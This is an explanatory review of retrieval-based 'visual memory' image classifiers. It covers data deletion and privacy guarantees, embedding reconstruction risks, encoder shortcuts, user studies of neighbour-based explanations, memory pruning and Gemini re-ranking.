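*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) builds on the visual memory but trains more of the system. Its classifier, MUNKEY, stores a trainable list of numbers for each training image, meant to hold details specific to that image. A frozen encoder finds the nearest stored images, and a trained network combines their lists with the query. Deleting an image removes its list at once, and Laguna and colleagues report better results than methods that adjust weights after training. However, the network that combines the lists was also trained on the deleted images, so they offer no formal guarantee. Instead, they test whether an attacker can tell which images were in the training set.

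Some language models also keep removable data outside their shared weights. In SILO, by Sewon Min and colleagues, text that may need deleting stays in a searchable database, and Liu reports that the system predicts text almost as well as a model trained on everything. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a separate module to train on their data while the shared model stays frozen. Removing a module removes its owner's data from the system, and when the team removed the news module, performance fell on news writing but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. To remove a single document, however, the owner would have to retrain the module, whereas a visual memory can drop one image. A module that stays in the system can also leak its data. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a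 model that had never seen the collection. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for sensitive data.

### How much does one stored image reveal?

Differential privacy limits how much a system's output can depend on any one person's data. Suppose that two datasets, D₁ and D₂, differ only in the example x. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private with respect to x if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

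Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, for example, including x can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. A small ε means an observer learns little about whether x was in the data. A nearest-neighbour vote is deterministic, so each outcome has probability 0 or 1, and the condition holds only if the output is the same with and without x.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether removing each stored ImageNet image would change the predicted label of any test image. For more than 99.4% of the stored images, removal changed no predicted labels. That leaves at most 0.6%, or up to about 7,700 images, whose removal would change at least one. The test takes little compute because the encoder was not trained on the stored images. If it had been, each removal would require training a new encoder.

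The result is reassuring about typical queries, but it is much weaker than differential privacy, which has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ in x. The check covers only one memory and one set of test images. An attacker could choose queries much closer to a stored photograph than any test image is, giving that photograph more influence on the vote.

Removing images one at a time also misses their combined effect. Suppose that a query's five nearest neighbours are four dogs and one wolf, and that the next two are wolves. Removing one dog brings in a wolf, but "dog" still wins by three votes to two. Removing two dogs makes "wolf" win by three to two. Each dog photograph passes the check on its own, but someone who owns two of them can change the result by withdrawing both. In their introduction, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues promise "privacy guarantees" for all real data, but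 for the stored images they measured only the influence of single images on one test set.

The check also assumes that outsiders see only the predicted labels. Geirhos and colleagues suggest keeping private data in memories on local devices. Such a memory can store embeddings without the images, but anyone who obtains the embeddings can still learn a lot from them. An attacker who has a photograph can embed it with a public encoder such as DINOv2 and look for an exact match in the memory.

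An attacker without the photograph can try to reconstruct it from its embedding. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a method that searches for an image whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as the given embedding. For CLIP embeddings, it uses an image generator instead. The paper cites earlier work showing that the vector that DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, uses to summarize a whole image contains a significant amount of information about the image's appearance.

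Later experiments show how much of an image DINOv2's outputs retain. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs images from four auxiliary vectors that a DINOv2 encoder produces, without using its features for individual patches. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) reconstructs images from DINOv2 features that include local detail, with a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full brightness range. These results show that an embedding is not anonymous merely because people cannot read it. However, neither method starts from the single vector per image that a visual memory stores, so the results do not show how well an attacker could reconstruct a stored photograph.

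Training the encoder on procedural images does not solve this problem. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, the procedural encoder retrieved faces with similar appearance and expressions, although its training data contained no faces, so its embeddings must contain information about appearance and expression. Keeping the memory on a local device limits who can access the embeddings, but they still need the same protection as the photographs. Deleting data also requires deleting any backup copies.

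## Do the retrieved examples explain a decision?

Researchers have to work backwards to explain a conventional network's prediction, for example by drawing a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, concluded that such methods do not yet sufficiently explain what networks have learned. A visual memory provides part of the explanation directly, because every prediction comes from a list of stored examples with labels and weights. Anyone can add up the votes to check the result, or delete an example or change its weight to see whether the prediction changes.

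Geirhos and colleagues illustrate decisions with five neighbours, but when 100 neighbours vote under RankVoting, the nearest five hold only about 35% of the weight. The number of neighbours that share the most common label is a useful summary of the full vote. With DINOv2, this count out of 100 is a good guide to how likely the prediction is to be correct.

The retrieved examples show which images decided the vote, but not which features made the encoder treat them as similar to the query. If a photograph of a wolf in snow retrieves five other photographs of wolves in snow, the encoder may have matched the animals, the snow or both, and the vote would be the same in each case.

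### What the encoder treats as similar

Geirhos had earlier co-written a paper on this problem, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the training data but is not what people wanted the network to learn. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features, such as background or texture, instead of those that make up the object. They then fail when the object appears somewhere unusual.

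An encoder that relies on a shortcut feature gives similar embeddings to images that share it, so a memory built on that encoder should inherit the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues do not test this for their own system, but Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, show an example from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labelled an ibex "parachute". The ibex's neighbours were parachutes against a similar blue sky with clouds, so here the shortcut is easy to guess from the neighbours.

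Other shortcuts are much harder to see. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten encoders for microscope images of tissue in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Laboratories stain tissue differently, which leaves traces of the medical centre in the images. The team classified cancer types by nearest neighbours and, for each error, checked which centre the neighbours of the wrong cancer type came from. They limited this analysis to two cancer types with images from all five centres, so 20% of these neighbours would share the query's centre by chance. With the encoder Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the query's centre in more than 95% of cases.

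All ten encoders showed some effect of this kind. Only one encoder's 50 nearest neighbours matched the query's cancer type more often than they matched its medical centre. This is direct evidence that a nearest-neighbour vote can inherit an encoder's shortcuts, although these encoders were built for pathology and did not include DINOv2 or CLIP.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, for traces of the camera and of image processing, such as JPEG compression. With a large CLIP model, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% with DINOv2 ViT-L14. The team also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each picture to search for its counterpart. One encoder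 with near-perfect results fell below 85% when all the other pictures in the database came from the query's type of camera. In those failures, a picture of something else ranked above a nearly identical picture of the same thing.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) later found a likely cause in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained networks on them. The more closely compression matched class, the more the compression of the stored images affected nearest-neighbour labels. Such correlations also occur naturally. In a large web collection, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting them to greyscale during training greatly reduced the effect of compression. DINOv2's training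 includes all three, which may explain why it is among the least sensitive encoders.

DINOv2 is therefore probably a safer choice than CLIP where cameras or file formats vary, but training without captions does not prevent shortcuts in general. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined two encoders trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. On photographs of fish, both responded to the people in the picture and not to the fish. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

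Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the similarity score for two images among pairs of features, one from each image. They found that CLIP had matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. BiLRP could help explain why an encoder matched a query with a particular neighbour. But it is related to the heatmap methods that Wichmann and Geirhos found insufficient, so the encoder's part of the decision remains as hard to explain as before.

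### Two small visual analyses

Geirhos and colleagues used the neighbours to examine errors on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. They show four randomly chosen errors, each with its five nearest neighbours, and four more in the appendix. For example, the system predicted a type of fence for an image labelled "teddy bear" and "unicycle" for one labelled "bow tie". The researchers found all the neighbours reasonable but not all the labels, and concluded that many of these errors raise questions about ImageNet-A's labels rather than the model.

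Eight images are a very small sample of the roughly 3,100 errors the system makes on ImageNet-A. If 30% of those errors were unreasonable, a random eight would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The method of judging is a bigger problem, because a nearest-neighbour search returns the most similar images it can find, and its errors will often look sensible next to them. It would be fairer to ask people which labels fit each photograph without showing them the neighbours or the prediction. The label may also be incomplete rather than wrong, since some photographs may contain both the labelled object and the predicted one.

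The other analysis uses images that contain several objects, which Geirhos and colleagues chose by hand. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour in the memory, subtracted its embedding from the image's, and searched again with the result. If the embedding of an image showing a dog and a bicycle is roughly the sum of a part for each, subtracting a dog's embedding should leave something close to a bicycle's.

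With DINOv2, the nearest neighbours mostly showed one of the objects, and the search after subtraction mostly found another. With CLIP, the neighbours often combined several objects. This suggests that an answer from a DINOv2 memory may depend on one object and not on the rest of the scene. The evidence is hand-picked pictures without scores, so it does not show how common either pattern is. Counting both patterns across randomly chosen images with known objects would measure this.

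### Do neighbours help people notice errors?

Seeing neighbours can change how people judge an image. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, in which people who saw similar training examples alongside a network's errors on handwritten digits rated the errors as "less incorrect" than people who saw only the errors. Geirhos and colleagues judged the ImageNet-A errors with the neighbours in view, so their judgements may have been affected in the same way.

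Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found a similar effect. They asked 149 people to say whether photographs showed baseball and to predict a classifier's output. People who saw only the photograph identified about 98% correctly. Those who also saw its four nearest neighbours identified 92% to 93% correctly. For one photograph, the share of correct answers dropped from 99% to 56%.

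The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers, but only a little. In the last round of 20 images, people who were shown the neighbours predicted an average of 14.3 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who weren't. Someone who always assumed that the classifier was right would have scored 14.

Giang Nguyen, Anh Nguyen and co-authors tested a more practical task, in which people decide whether to accept a classifier's label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), people saw three neighbours, which were similar training images from the predicted class. These images helped people judge labels for ImageNet's everyday objects but made them worse at judging dog breeds. That experiment's classifier was a conventional network, which had not used the neighbours to decide. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues showed people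 up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the winning label, which is closer to inspecting a visual memory.

| Study and task | Correct without neighbours | Correct with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues: predict the classifier's answer | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021: judge ImageNet labels | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021: judge dog-breed labels | 61.7% | 57.2% |
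| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022: judge ImageNet labels | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022: judge bird labels | 65.5% | 64.8% |

In the 2022 comparison, people who saw neighbours rejected only 33% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41% for people who saw none. The two groups judged different classifiers' answers on different images, so the comparison is not clean, but the result is still worrying. Lay people can seldom tell similar species apart, and five similar-looking birds with the same label make that label look right.

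Showing neighbours with other labels reduces this problem. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, showed 60 people five bird images, either all from the predicted species or one from each of the five most likely species. People rejected 22% of the wrong labels when the images came from one species and 49% when they came from five. With five species, they also accepted fewer of the correct labels (80% instead of 91%), but their overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. A visual memory can easily provide such a display, because the neighbours it retrieves often include examples with labels other than the predicted one.

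### Changing the votes

Memory pruning, which removes or weakens stored examples that often contribute to errors, is the clearest test of whether people can improve decisions by changing the memory. To find these examples, Geirhos and colleagues classified every ImageNet training image using 100 neighbours retrieved from the other training images, then counted how many wrong decisions each stored image had contributed to. Measuring each image's influence exactly in a conventional network would instead require training 1.28 million networks, each without one image.

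Hard pruning deletes every image that contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions. With DINOv2 ViT-L14, this removed 26,257 images, about 2% of the memory, and raised RankVoting's accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%. Soft pruning keeps all the images but multiplies each one's vote by

1.75 / (1 + number of errors)

Under soft pruning, an image with no errors keeps its full voting weight. One error reduces the weight to 88% of the original, ten errors to 16%, and 100 errors to 2%. Soft pruning raised accuracy to 84.1%, with about 250 more of the 50,000 validation images labeled correctly.

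In the earlier example with neighbours labelled A, A, B, B, B, label A won by 0.83 to 0.62. If the first neighbour had contributed to ten errors, its weight would fall from 0.50 to about 0.08. A's total would then be 0.41, and B would win. Three errors would be enough to change the result.

All these accuracies are slightly inflated, because for each method Geirhos and colleagues tried every number of neighbours from 1 to 100 on the validation images and reported the best score. They did this for both the pruned and unpruned memories, so it should not explain much of soft pruning's gain. But hard pruning's gain of 0.1 points is small enough to need confirmation on other data.

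The formula is also crude, because it counts errors but ignores successes. An image that helped with 1,000 correct decisions and contributed to ten wrong ones keeps only 16% of its vote. Wrong labels can distort the count too. If an annotator has labelled a tiger "tiger cat", the formula counts an error against each correctly labelled tiger that outvotes this label. Using each image's error rate instead of its error count would take successes into account, but wrong labels would still distort the result.

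Pruning shows that the retrieved examples determine the answer, and that changing their weights can make the system more accurate. It does not change which images the encoder treats as similar, so after soft pruning the ibex image would still retrieve parachutes, although their votes might count for less.

### When Gemini makes the choice

Re-ranking with Gemini gives the highest accuracy, but no visible rule connects the neighbours to the answer. Gemini has also learned from its own training data, so it could choose a label that few of the neighbours have, and deleting an image from the memory would not delete anything Gemini had learned about similar images.

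People can still remove a neighbour or change its label and ask Gemini again. But soft pruning has no direct equivalent, because Gemini's input contains no vote weights to reduce.

Re-ranking can be transparent. One of the systems that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2022 divides the query into 49 patches and looks for matching patches in each of the 50 nearest images. It ranks these images by their five best matches, and the top 20 vote on the label. It shows users the matched patches as boxes on the images. The system labelled the ibex correctly, mostly by matching parts of the animal instead of the sky. In the bird study, people who saw the boxes rejected 53% of its wrong labels, compared with 33% for plain neighbours. But on ordinary ImageNet images, it was slightly less accurate than the plain vote (74.4% compared with 74.8%). Gemini, in contrast, added almost five points to the accuracy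 of a much stronger encoder.
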